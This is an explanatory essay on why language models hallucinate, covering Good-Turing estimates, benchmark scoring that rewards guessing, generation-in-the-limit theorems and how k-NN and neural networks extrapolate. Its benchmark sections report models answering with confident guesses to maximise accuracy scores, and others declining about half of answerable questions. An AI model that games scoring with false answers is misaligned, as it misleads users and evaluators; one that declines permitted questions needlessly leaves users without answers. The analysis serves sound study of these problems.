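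The theorem also shows that some calibrated model does nearly as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c |E_c| + 1) + 13/\sqrt N$, which is 20.1% in the example with 100 million training examples. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs this model, which is a lookup table with a rule for new questions. It memorises every answer in the training data. When a question is new, it says "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random.

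### The same number counts the refusals

Alan Turing devised the use of the singleton rate to estimate the chance of seeing something new, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953 in a paper on how common different species are. If 20 of the 100 butterflies you have caught are the only ones of their species in your net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

To see why, take a store with ten records of birthdays: five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for two people you have never heard of. Set one record aside and ask whether the other nine could have answered it. They fail only if the record is a singleton, which is true of two records in ten. If queries come from the same source as the records, the next query is in much the same position as the record you set aside, so the table will have no answer about 20% of the time. (The rate counts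 records. Half of the four people in this store are singletons, but the estimate is still 20%.)

In symbols, if a query is $x$ with probability $P(x)$, the expected share of queries that a table of $n$ records cannot answer is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big(1 - P(x)\big)^n ,$$

the chance that the query is $x$ and that none of the records is. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes that this equals the expected share of singletons among $n+1$ records exactly. The supplement bounds how far the observed rate can stray from the true share of queries that have an answer but are missing from the data. With 100 million examples, the gap is at most 0.11 percentage points, with 99% probability.

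So when the singleton rate is 20%, an exact table declines about 20% of queries, and a calibrated model gets about 20% wrong. They lack the same facts and differ in what they do about it. Suppose 365,000 people each ask for a birthday, every question has an answer, and 20% of the answers are missing from the data:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 292,000 | 0 | 73,000 |
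| Table that guesses when it has no entry | 292,200 | 72,800 | 0 |

If the table guessed instead of returning no answer, it would give 200 more correct answers and 72,800 more false ones. It's hard to think of a use where that would be better.

The theorem's bound does not constrain the table because the table is badly calibrated. It gives each of its outputs a probability of 1, so they are all above the threshold, but they account for only 80% of the training distribution. This makes $\delta$ about 20%, and subtracting it from the bound leaves nothing.

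### When refusing costs more

Refusing to guess looks like such a good trade because of how the theorem defines a fact. Each question has one correct answer, written in one way, and that answer is random and independent of all the others. Most questions aren't like this. A table of sums that lacks 3+8 would return no answer for it, although anyone who had worked out the rule from the other entries would get it right. That is presumably why the counterexample includes a calculator, which computes answers instead of looking them up. The price of a flat is an intermediate case, because the prices of similar flats are strong evidence of it but don't determine it. The more the stored answers reveal about the missing one, the more a table gives up by not answering.

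One experiment in the *Nature* version gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers are lost by declining to guess on real trivia. With an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. When the prompt added that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered 21.8% correctly, got 76.7% wrong and declined just 1.5%. If its other answers stayed about the same, the additional answers were right about 9% of the time. That is far better than 1 in 365, but it still means about ten new errors for every new correct answer.

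The theorem also assumes clean training data. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to raise the error rate further, as they would for a table. More important for far queries, the theorem assumes that queries come from the same distribution as the training examples, which the *Nature* version describes as unrealistic. The Good-Turing estimate also depends on this assumption. Suppose the records come from newspaper obituaries and have a singleton rate of 20%, but users ask about their own living relatives. The table will decline nearly every query, and nothing in the store would have predicted this, because the singleton rate describes only queries that resemble the records. A calibrated guesser would do no better, since nearly all its answers would be wrong.

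Generative models also make errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' references, so few of them should be singletons. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model representing such facts poorly, and note that a database of titles filled from the same training data is more reliable here than a neural network. A lookup gives nothing up in this case, because the facts are in the data and the generative model fails to reproduce them reliably.

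### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' tendency to guess rather than decline to the way the models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess might earn the point and can't lose one, so the best strategy is always to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might score it lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

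On the birthday questions, the table that guesses scores 80.05% under this rule and the one that declines scores 80.00%, so a leaderboard would rank the guessing table first despite its 72,800 false statements. Similarly, on SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini hardly ever declined, and it was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8%. It still had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made about a quarter as many errors.

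The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points, then answering with a probability $q$ of being right earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average. This is positive only when

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. For birthdays, a table that declines to answer outscores one that guesses if the penalty is more than 1/364 of a point. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it.

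In a February 2026 test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have rejected the method. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the method raised every model's score on the same outputs (GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28). When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the method never lowered the score, even with no penalty, because the models could then use the rule to decide when to guess.

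Blind guesses are worth more on yes-or-no questions, where half of them are right. *Answer or Abstain* works out the worst case for a full table of such questions. The option to decline doesn't reduce the expected loss at a threshold of 50%, but it halves the loss at 75% and cuts it to a fifth at 90%. At 90%, the penalty for an error is 9 points, so an error leaves you 10 points worse off than a correct answer would. Compared with a correct answer, a coin toss therefore loses 5 points on average, while declining loses 1.

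Even models that know a lot become less useful when they decline many questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, compares two small models that were each right 38.80% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B declined more often and hallucinated in 30.00% of its responses, against 58.67% for Gemma-2-9B. But some stronger models declined about half of the questions (49.40% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 55.93% for GPT-oss-20B), which *KGHaluBench* counts as a failing. A user who asks about an obscure town gets no answer from a model that declines the question, just as they would get none from a lookup table that declines it.

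### Producing something new

"I don't know" is an acceptable reply to a question, but tasks such as writing a new poem or designing a new molecule have no such fallback. They require something that isn't in the stored data, and a lookup that returns whole items can't supply it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this task as a game between an adversary and a generator. A *language* here is any infinite set of strings, and both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually showing all of them. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't shown. It wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to $K$. Nobody tells it whether an output was right. A lookup loses this game at once because it can return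 only strings the adversary has already shown.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of candidates (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some generator wins. This is surprising because Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) showed that working out which language is $K$ is impossible for most interesting lists.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how both can be true. Let the strings be integers. The candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer $a$, "$a$ and everything above it". Suppose you have seen the numbers from −5 to 40. You can safely say 41, which belongs to every candidate that fits, but not −6, because $K$ might start at −5. The adversary can wait until you conclude that $K$ starts at −5, then reveal −6, wait until you conclude that it starts at −6, then reveal −7, and so on. You never learn whether $K$ has a lowest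 number, but you can always produce a correct new number by choosing one higher than any you have seen.

If $K$ is all the integers, the safe strategy never produces any number below the lowest one you have seen, even though those numbers are correct too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this the tension between *validity*, producing only correct outputs, and *breadth*, producing the full range of them. Their general method has the same weakness, since it keeps switching to narrower sets of strings to avoid incorrect outputs.

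Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator could have both. In their version the examples $S_n$ are $n$ random draws from $K$, and $G_n$ is the set of strings that the trained generator can output. The two requirements are

$$\Pr[\,G_n \subseteq K \setminus S_n\,] \to 1 \;\text{ (validity)}, \qquad \Pr[\,G_n \supseteq K \setminus S_n\,] \to 1 \;\text{ (breadth)},$$

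where $K \setminus S_n$ is the part of $K$ that the examples have not shown. They prove that no generator can meet both whenever identifying $K$ is impossible in Gold and Angluin's sense. The reason is that a generator with exactly the right range would give the language away: you could check which strings it is able to produce and read off $K$. The proof needs this check to be computable, which it is for any model that writes one word-piece at a time. Validity alone is achievable for every countable collection, and the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

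The theorem rules out only *complete* coverage, and most purposes need far less. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of $K$ in order and measured what share of the first $n$ a generator eventually produces as $n$ grows. The original method can score zero, but they found one that always scores above zero, and *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the guarantee now stands at one half for every countable collection. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary reveals one string for each one the generator outputs and can claim about half of them first. A generator can therefore stop making errors and still achieve the highest coverage that any method can guarantee by this measure.

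However, that half can be unevenly spread. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every large region, so that covering one topic well can't make up for neglecting another. For some collections of languages, no generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee any such local coverage. Allowing errors doesn't always help either. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct an uncountable collection for which every generator covers a vanishing share of the language in the worst case, however many errors it makes.

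Kalavasis and colleagues show that a designer can achieve both validity and full breadth, for every countable collection, if the generator also sees examples of strings that do *not* belong to $K$. They suggest that human feedback after the first stage of training may provide such examples for language models. In the integer game, a single reliable statement that −6 is wrong would be enough to determine where $K$ starts. A store of correct answers contains no negative examples, so it can't show where the correct answers stop.

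### A table that contains everything

One could try to avoid the problem by making the store complete. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined doing this for conversation. Programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that sensible behaviour alone therefore can't prove intelligence.

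Block's machine never has to decline or guess, because it looks up the entire conversation so far in a store with no missing entries. Its replies are sensible but not necessarily true. If the programmers had written only true ones, the machine would be a lookup with full coverage and no errors.

Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, and it could never exist in practice. Suppose that just two words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, which is a very low estimate. A 300-word conversation, which takes a few minutes, would then have $2^{300}$ possible versions, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

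Some stores could be complete because they cover a narrow enough set of questions. A table with the birthday of everyone alive needs about 8 billion rows, which is an ordinary size for a database, but filling it is harder than storing it. If records arrived at random, with each person equally likely, 8 billion of them would cover only 63% of people because of repeats, and covering 99% would take about 37 billion. Even then, the table could answer only questions worded as they were stored, and accepting close matches would bring back the risk of misapplied answers.

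## What k-NN predicts beyond the edge of its data

Unlike an exact lookup table, plain k-NN returns a prediction for every query. Past the edge of the data, the prediction soon stops changing because the same few boundary examples remain the nearest however far out the query moves.

Suppose a k-NN predictor with $k = 3$ stores eleven examples of the rule $y = 2x$, at $x = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$. For a query at 0.5, it averages the answers at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and correctly predicts 1.0. For any query above 0.85, the three nearest examples are at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Their answers are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, so the prediction is 1.8. It is still 1.8 at $x = 3$ and at $x = 1{,}000$, because there are no stored examples beyond $x = 1$.

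The same thing happens with many inputs. Let the query move away in a fixed direction $u$ (a vector of length 1), so that after a distance $t$ it is at $tu$. Its squared distance from the stored input $x_i$ is

$$\|tu - x_i\|^2 = t^2 - 2t\,(u \cdot x_i) + \|x_i\|^2 .$$

The $t^2$ is the same for every example, and the last term doesn't grow with $t$. Once $t$ is large, the middle term determines the order, so the nearest examples are those with the largest $u \cdot x_i$, which lie farthest out in the direction of travel. The prediction therefore settles on a constant that depends on the direction. The estate agent's predictor settles on the prices of the largest flats in the files if you ask about larger and larger flats, and on the prices of the oldest if you ask about older and older ones.

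Giving closer neighbours more weight hardly changes this. With inverse-square weights, the prediction at $x = 3$ is 1.813, and it approaches 1.8 as the query moves away because the ratios between the three distances approach 1. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a query is far from the data when it points in an unusual direction, and lengthening the query vector has no effect.

### A floor and a ceiling

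A k-NN predictor averages the prices of neighbouring examples, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of prices in its training data. It will never value a flat at minus £50,000 or £40 billion, which is an advantage over methods that can. But it also can't correctly price a mansion worth more than any property in the data.

Predictions are limited to a range slightly narrower than that of the stored answers. Haara and Kangas (2012) point out in *Comparing K Nearest Neighbours Methods and Linear Regression* that no prediction can exceed the average of the $k$ largest stored answers or fall below the average of the $k$ smallest. In the example, predictions must lie between 0.2 and 1.8. Even at $x = 1$, where the correct answer of 2 is stored, the prediction is 1.8.

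Inside the range of the data, this does less harm than one might expect. Haara and Kangas predicted the heights and survival of trees from their trunk diameters, using simulated forests based on Finnish survey data. Linear regression and k-NN had similar average errors, but k-NN was less biased for trees of extreme diameter, especially when the true relationship was strongly curved. k-NN needed only a few very thick trees in the stored data to make roughly correct predictions for thick trees, while the regression formula had to fit all sizes at once. The experiment did not include trees beyond the stored range, where Haara and Kangas expect that regression could also make large errors.

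A fitted line can leave the range because it gives some examples negative weight, as *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (2017) explains. Draw a line through the last two stored points, 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 2 at $x = 1$, and extend it to $x = 3$. The prediction is

$$-20 \times 1.8 + 21 \times 2 = 6 .$$

Weights this large magnify any error in the data. If someone had recorded the last answer as 2.1 instead of 2, this line would predict 8.1. The same error would move the prediction by only 0.12 for a line fitted to all eleven points, and by 0.03 for k-NN. Because k-NN's weights are never negative and add up to 1, it can't magnify a recording error, but it also can't follow a trend.

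Chen and Shah give k-NN's worst-case error for queries in poorly covered regions as $y_{\max} - y_{\min}$, the width of the range of answers, which is 2 in the example. This bound holds only if the true answer also lies in that range, which the store does not guarantee.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Whether 1.8 is a good prediction at $x = 3$ depends on how the rule behaves beyond $x = 1$. All eleven examples fit perfectly whether the line continues or levels off at 2. If it continues, the true answer is 6, so k-NN is wrong by 4.2 and a fitted line is exactly right. If it levels off, k-NN is wrong by 0.2 and the fitted line by 4.

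More examples between 0 and 1 would not help. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on any method that tries to pick the true curve out of two candidates from $n$ noisy observations. For at least one of the candidates, the chance of picking correctly when it is the true one is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

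where $\varepsilon$ is the typical gap between the two curves inside the observed range, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example the two curves coincide up to $x = 1$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and the limit is $\Phi(0)$, or one half, for every $n$. A coin toss does as well. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose between models, is no exception, because it tests each model on held-out examples from the same range.

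A little data from just past the edge helps far more. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and we measure the answer at $x = 1.5$, where one curve gives 3 and the other gives 2. A second result by Aguilar and colleagues implies that one such measurement identifies the right curve 84% of the time, and four measurements 98% of the time.

Without such data, predictions depend on the designer's assumptions, which can enter through the choice of inputs. In one experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network on the curve $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Its average error was 156% of the average size of the true values. When they gave an identical network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, the error fell to 0.3%. The change helps because points outside the training range now have the same inputs as points inside it. For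 example, $x = 7$ has the same sine and cosine as $x = 0.717$. The change would help a k-NN predictor in the same way.

But using the new inputs means assuming that the pattern repeats. Aguilar and colleagues also scored the network with these inputs against a polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine curve on the training range and diverges sharply from it beyond that range. The network was wrong by 99.8%.

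### What the ceiling costs when the pattern continues

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the same rule holds within and beyond the training data. They turned 100 school maths problems into tables, where each row lists some quantities, such as a price, a discount and a tax rate, and the answer a program computed from them. For each problem, they took 128 rows and held back the 20% with the largest answers as queries. About 96% of these queries had a true answer larger than any in the training rows.

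They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always giving the queries' own average, and negative for anything worse. These are the median scores across the 100 problems:

| Method | Median $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| k-NN with five neighbours | −4.03 |
| Always returning the largest stored answer | −1.67 |
| Straight-line regression | −0.76 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.94 |
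| Automated search for a short formula | 1.00 |

The formula search answered every query exactly in 72 of the 100 problems, so the rows usually contained enough information to recover the rule. k-NN cannot predict above the largest stored answer, but that limit explains only part of its failure, because always predicting the largest stored answer did better. The rest comes from averaging neighbours whose answers were lower than that maximum.

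In 82% of these queries, every main input was within its training range, and the answer was high only because several fairly high values occurred together. A k-NN predictor can therefore hit its ceiling even when no single input looks unusual. However, Cheng and colleagues chose the queries by the size of their answers, which guarantees that a bounded method fails. Their test measures how large the errors are when the true answer is above the ceiling, but not how often this happens.

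They also showed the rows to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, and asked it for the missing numbers. It got 39% of the queries exactly right, compared with 0.1% for k-NN, but its median $R^2$ was −1.25. It seems to have found the rule in about a third of the problems and been far off in most of the others.

### A unanimous vote for the wrong answer

When the answers are categories, the constant prediction takes the form of a vote. Suppose a store holds five mice, weighing 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 grams, and five rats, weighing 296, 298, 300, 302 and 304 grams. With $k = 5$ and weight as the only input, three queries come out as follows:

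| Query | Vote | Distance to nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 300 g | 5 of 5 for rat | 0 g |
| 161 g | 3 of 5 for rat | 135 g |
| 5,000,000 g (an elephant) | 5 of 5 for rat | 4,999,696 g |

The elephant gets the same unanimous vote as a real rat, and a stronger one than an animal halfway between the clusters. Vote share measures how much the neighbours agree. They disagree near the border between two categories, and a query that moves away from both clusters usually moves away from that border too.

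People often read the vote share as a probability, and with unlimited data there is a good argument for doing so. If $k_i$ of the $k$ neighbours belong to category $i$, then $k_i/k$ converges to the true probability of that category as the store grows. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, notes that this estimate omits the distances because they shrink to zero in the limit. The elephant's neighbours are nearly five tonnes away, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Weighting the votes by inverse distance doesn't help, because when all five neighbours are rats, rats still have 100% of the weight.

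Dalitz's survey follows Dubuisson and Masson in separating two reasons for declining to classify a query. An *ambiguity reject* is for queries whose neighbours disagree, and a *distance reject* is for queries too far from every stored example. A threshold on vote share provides only the ambiguity reject. It would reject the 161-gram animal but accept the elephant, so rejecting the elephant requires a separate check on distance.

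### What other predictors do past the edge

Other methods must also make a prediction at $x = 3$, and their predictions differ widely. The table assumes a decision tree with one example in each final group, and a Gaussian process whose starting guess is the average stored answer, 1.

| Predictor | Prediction at $x = 3$ | Error if the line continues | Error if it levels off at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
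| k-NN, $k = 3$ | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gaussian process, short-range kernel | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Deep network that drifts to the training average | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ReLU network that has learned the line | 6 | 0 | 4 |

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is $x$ above 0.95?", and returns the average answer of the group where the query ends up. Once an input is past the last threshold, increasing it further doesn't change the prediction, as expected of a method that Chen and Shah count as a kind of nearest-neighbour prediction. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that this hurt XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many trees. On the most stressful day in the data, one input reached 15.3, although it had never exceeded 7.5 in training. XGBoost's $R^2$ was −12.46 and −113.44 on two alarm thresholds,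 although it had been the strongest model for some of the other quantities. The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely, but one extreme day is weak evidence for that recommendation.

Some neural networks also make predictions that stay roughly within the range of their data. TabPFN takes a whole table of examples as input and predicts the answers for new rows. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that version 2, when used for forecasting, keeps its predictions within or close to the range of the values it has been given. TabPFN's developers had trained it on tables split at random into examples and queries, so few queries had answers outside the range of the examples. The limit doesn't seem to be permanent, since version 2.5 reached a median $R^2$ of 0.76 in the test by Cheng and colleagues, compared with −1.34 for version 2.

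#### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* starts from a *prior*, which is a guess about the answers before seeing any data. It consists of an expected answer $m(x)$ and a *kernel* $k(x, x')$, a function that sets how closely the answers at two inputs should vary together. Given stored inputs $X$ and answers $y$, the prediction at a query $x_*$ and its variance are

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big(y - m(X)\big), \qquad s^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

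$K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of stored inputs, $k_*$ holds those between the query and each stored input, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Standard kernels shrink towards zero with distance, so $k_*$ and every term containing it vanish far from the data. There, the prediction returns to $m(x_*)$ and the variance rises to its prior value. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) calls this area the "prior region".

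In the worked example, this gives a worse prediction than k-NN whether the truth levels off or the line continues. Its advantage over k-NN is that it also gives a wide margin of error, but that margin depends on the prior. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) points out that the variance formula contains only the positions of the inputs, the kernel and the noise level, not the stored answers $y$. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the 95% range at $x = 3$ runs from about −1 to 3, which includes the answer if the truth levels off but misses it badly if the line continues.

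A better prior can come from earlier datasets of the same kind. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the prior this way and describes standard kernels as poorly suited to extrapolation. If the earlier curves kept rising past the point where the new data ends, the prediction can rise there too.

#### ReLU networks

Many neural networks are built from the function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a straight-line (affine) function in each. A query moving outward in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each output changes at a constant rate.

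Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 100% as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. A classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Far from the data, the scores grow at different constant rates, so the gap between the top two keeps widening. With two categories and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's confidence in the leading one is 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20. k-NN was similarly confident about the elephant, whose neighbours all voted for the same category, but the network becomes this confident without looking up any examples.

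They also proved that a related method, the *radial basis function network*, avoids the problem. Each stored example adds an amount to the scores that shrinks with distance. Far from all examples, every score is close to zero, so the categories come out equally likely. The elephant would get about 50% mouse and 50% rat. Distance-weighted k-NN lacks this protection because the shrinking cancels out, as it did with the flat prices.

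The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. More recent work shows that predictions far from the data depend heavily on the details of the network. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on $y = x^2$ between −3 and 3. At $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000, a network using GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models, returned about 1,100. A 1-NN predictor with the same data would return about 9. A network built from sigmoid functions, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off at around 20. A ReLU network can extrapolate almost perfectly when the true rule consists of straight pieces, as $y = |x|$ does, and the data covers every bend.

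*Layer normalisation*, a common component that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread, can remove the unlimited growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps its expected output bounded, however far away the query is. In their tests on a line, a parabola and a sine wave, ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line past the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off, much as k-NN does. The proof is for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, and the bound can be far looser than k-NN's because it grows with the number of training examples.

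#### Drifting towards one answer

For large networks with images or text as input, the typical pattern may be different again. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifted inputs, such as blurred faces or sketches in place of photographs. The less the new inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs moved to a single constant. That constant was near the best answer a model could give without seeing the input:

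$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty that training minimises. For squared error this is the average training answer, which is what k-NN predicts when $k = n$. For a classifier it is the frequency of each category, so confidence usually falls as inputs become stranger.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers of the networks. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals there, so the output came mostly from constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input. The exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool a classifier, which produced stronger signals and moved the output away from the constant prediction. Faces with speckled noise had the same effect in a model that estimates age, possibly because the model treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

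Rocha and colleagues say these results are compatible with the runaway ReLU networks. Outputs grow without limit in networks with a few inputs, no normalisation and an unrestricted numerical output, while the drift occurs in large networks whose normalisation or output format limits what they can return. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible middling answer can be more dangerous than an absurd one because it arouses less suspicion. This also applies to the 1.8 that k-NN predicts.

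A designer can use this drift by making the constant a safe output. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible action on images from ten categories. The reward was 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining. Blindly naming a category gets an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a model that drifts towards the average rewards will decline. As the images got noisier, this model declined more and more often, while an ordinary classifier never did. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found a related effect in language models, whose wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the last stage of training. Pairing those training questions with "I don't know" can therefore make it the default answer.

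One could try the same with k-NN by storing five animals of about a kilogram, labelled "neither". The vote on the elephant would then be unanimously "neither". This works with one input, because all animals that are too heavy lie in the same direction from the data. With hundreds of inputs there are far too many directions to cover, and as Dalitz notes, we can't tell from the training data what the unknown cases will look like.

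## How error grows when queries move to sparse regions

Many queries lie within the range of the data but in a region where the store holds few examples. Their nearest neighbours are further away than usual, though still more useful than the elephant's. When the answers are numbers, a short calculation gives an upper bound on k-NN's error for such a query.

Let $f(x)$ be the true average answer for input $x$. Each stored answer equals $f$ at its own input plus some noise, $y_{(i)} = f(x_{(i)}) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms are independent, average zero and have variance $s^2$. The error of the k-NN average $\hat f(x)$ then splits in two:

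$$\hat f(x) - f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[f(x_{(i)}) - f(x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i .$$

Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that the $k$-th neighbour lies at distance $R$. All $k$ neighbours are within $R$ of the query, so the sum in square brackets contributes at most $LR$. The noise contributes zero on average, with variance $s^2/k$, because independent errors partly cancel. Squaring and averaging over the noise gives

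$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; L^2R^2 + \frac{s^2}{k} .$$

Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, derive a bound of the same form for fixed-radius prediction.

Suppose the estate agent compares flats by floor area alone, the average price changes by at most £4,000 per square metre, and individual sales scatter around the average with a standard deviation of £20,000. With $k = 10$, if the tenth-nearest flat differs in area by 1 square metre, the typical error is at most about £7,500, mostly from noise. If it differs by 20 square metres, the limit rises to about £80,250, and noise accounts for less than 1% of the squared error.

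Covariate shift does not change the correct answer to each input, so it leaves $L$ and $s$ unchanged and, for a fixed $k$, can raise the bound only by increasing $R$. The bound also shows that a good distance function must place inputs with very different answers far apart. The questions about pausing and cancelling a subscription are a tiny distance apart but have completely different answers, so $L$ is enormous and a small $R$ guarantees very little.

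### How far away the neighbours are

If the stored examples have density $p(x)$ around the query, a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions contains about $n\,p(x)\,R^d$ of them, ignoring a constant. Setting this equal to $k$ gives the approximation that Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, uses:

$$R \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{1/d}.$$

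Where the stored examples are 100 times sparser, $R$ grows by a factor of $100^{1/d}$. The table shows how wide a cube around the query must be to hold ten examples on average, when a million examples are spread evenly over $d$ inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The width is given as a share of each input's range.

| Number of inputs | Width at normal density | Width where the store is 100 times thinner | Stretch |
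|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.32% | 3.2% | 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 32% | 50% | 1.6 |

With one input, moving to the sparse region makes the neighbours 100 times farther away, but they are still very close. With ten inputs, the move hardly matters because the neighbours were already far away. Shrinking the ten-input cube to a width of 10% would take a hundred billion examples.

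The problem is often less severe in real data, because inputs tend to vary together. If size and age determine all fifty measurements of a flat, the flats lie on a two-dimensional surface, and neighbours are about as close as with two inputs. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proves that the error of nearest-neighbour estimates of an average shrinks at a rate that depends on the dimension of such a surface, and that the user doesn't need to know this dimension.

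### Waiting for the same weather twice

Weather forecasters once hoped to make predictions by finding a past day when the atmosphere looked like today's, called an *analogue*, and seeing what happened next. In *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, Van Den Dool (1994) calculated that it would take about $10^{30}$ years to find two flow patterns that match across the Northern Hemisphere to within measurement error, compared with the universe's age of about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years.

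The number is so large because the chances multiply. If a match required 30 independent features to agree, each with a one-in-ten chance, only one past map in $10^{30}$ would match today's. These figures are made up, but the real calculation also depends on the number of independent features. Matching a small region, or only two or three features, is far easier. Van Den Dool also proposed combining many past patterns into an artificial analogue, and found at least one task where this worked better than the best real match.

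Even a much simpler lookup has trouble forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), a post on the US government site climate.gov, compares sea surface temperatures in one region over the 13 months up to September 2014 with the same months in earlier years back to 1950 and picks the six closest matches. Three of those years led to an El Niño winter and three did not. January temperatures in those six winters ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. That range is slightly narrower than six random years would give, but wider than that of the best forecasting models.

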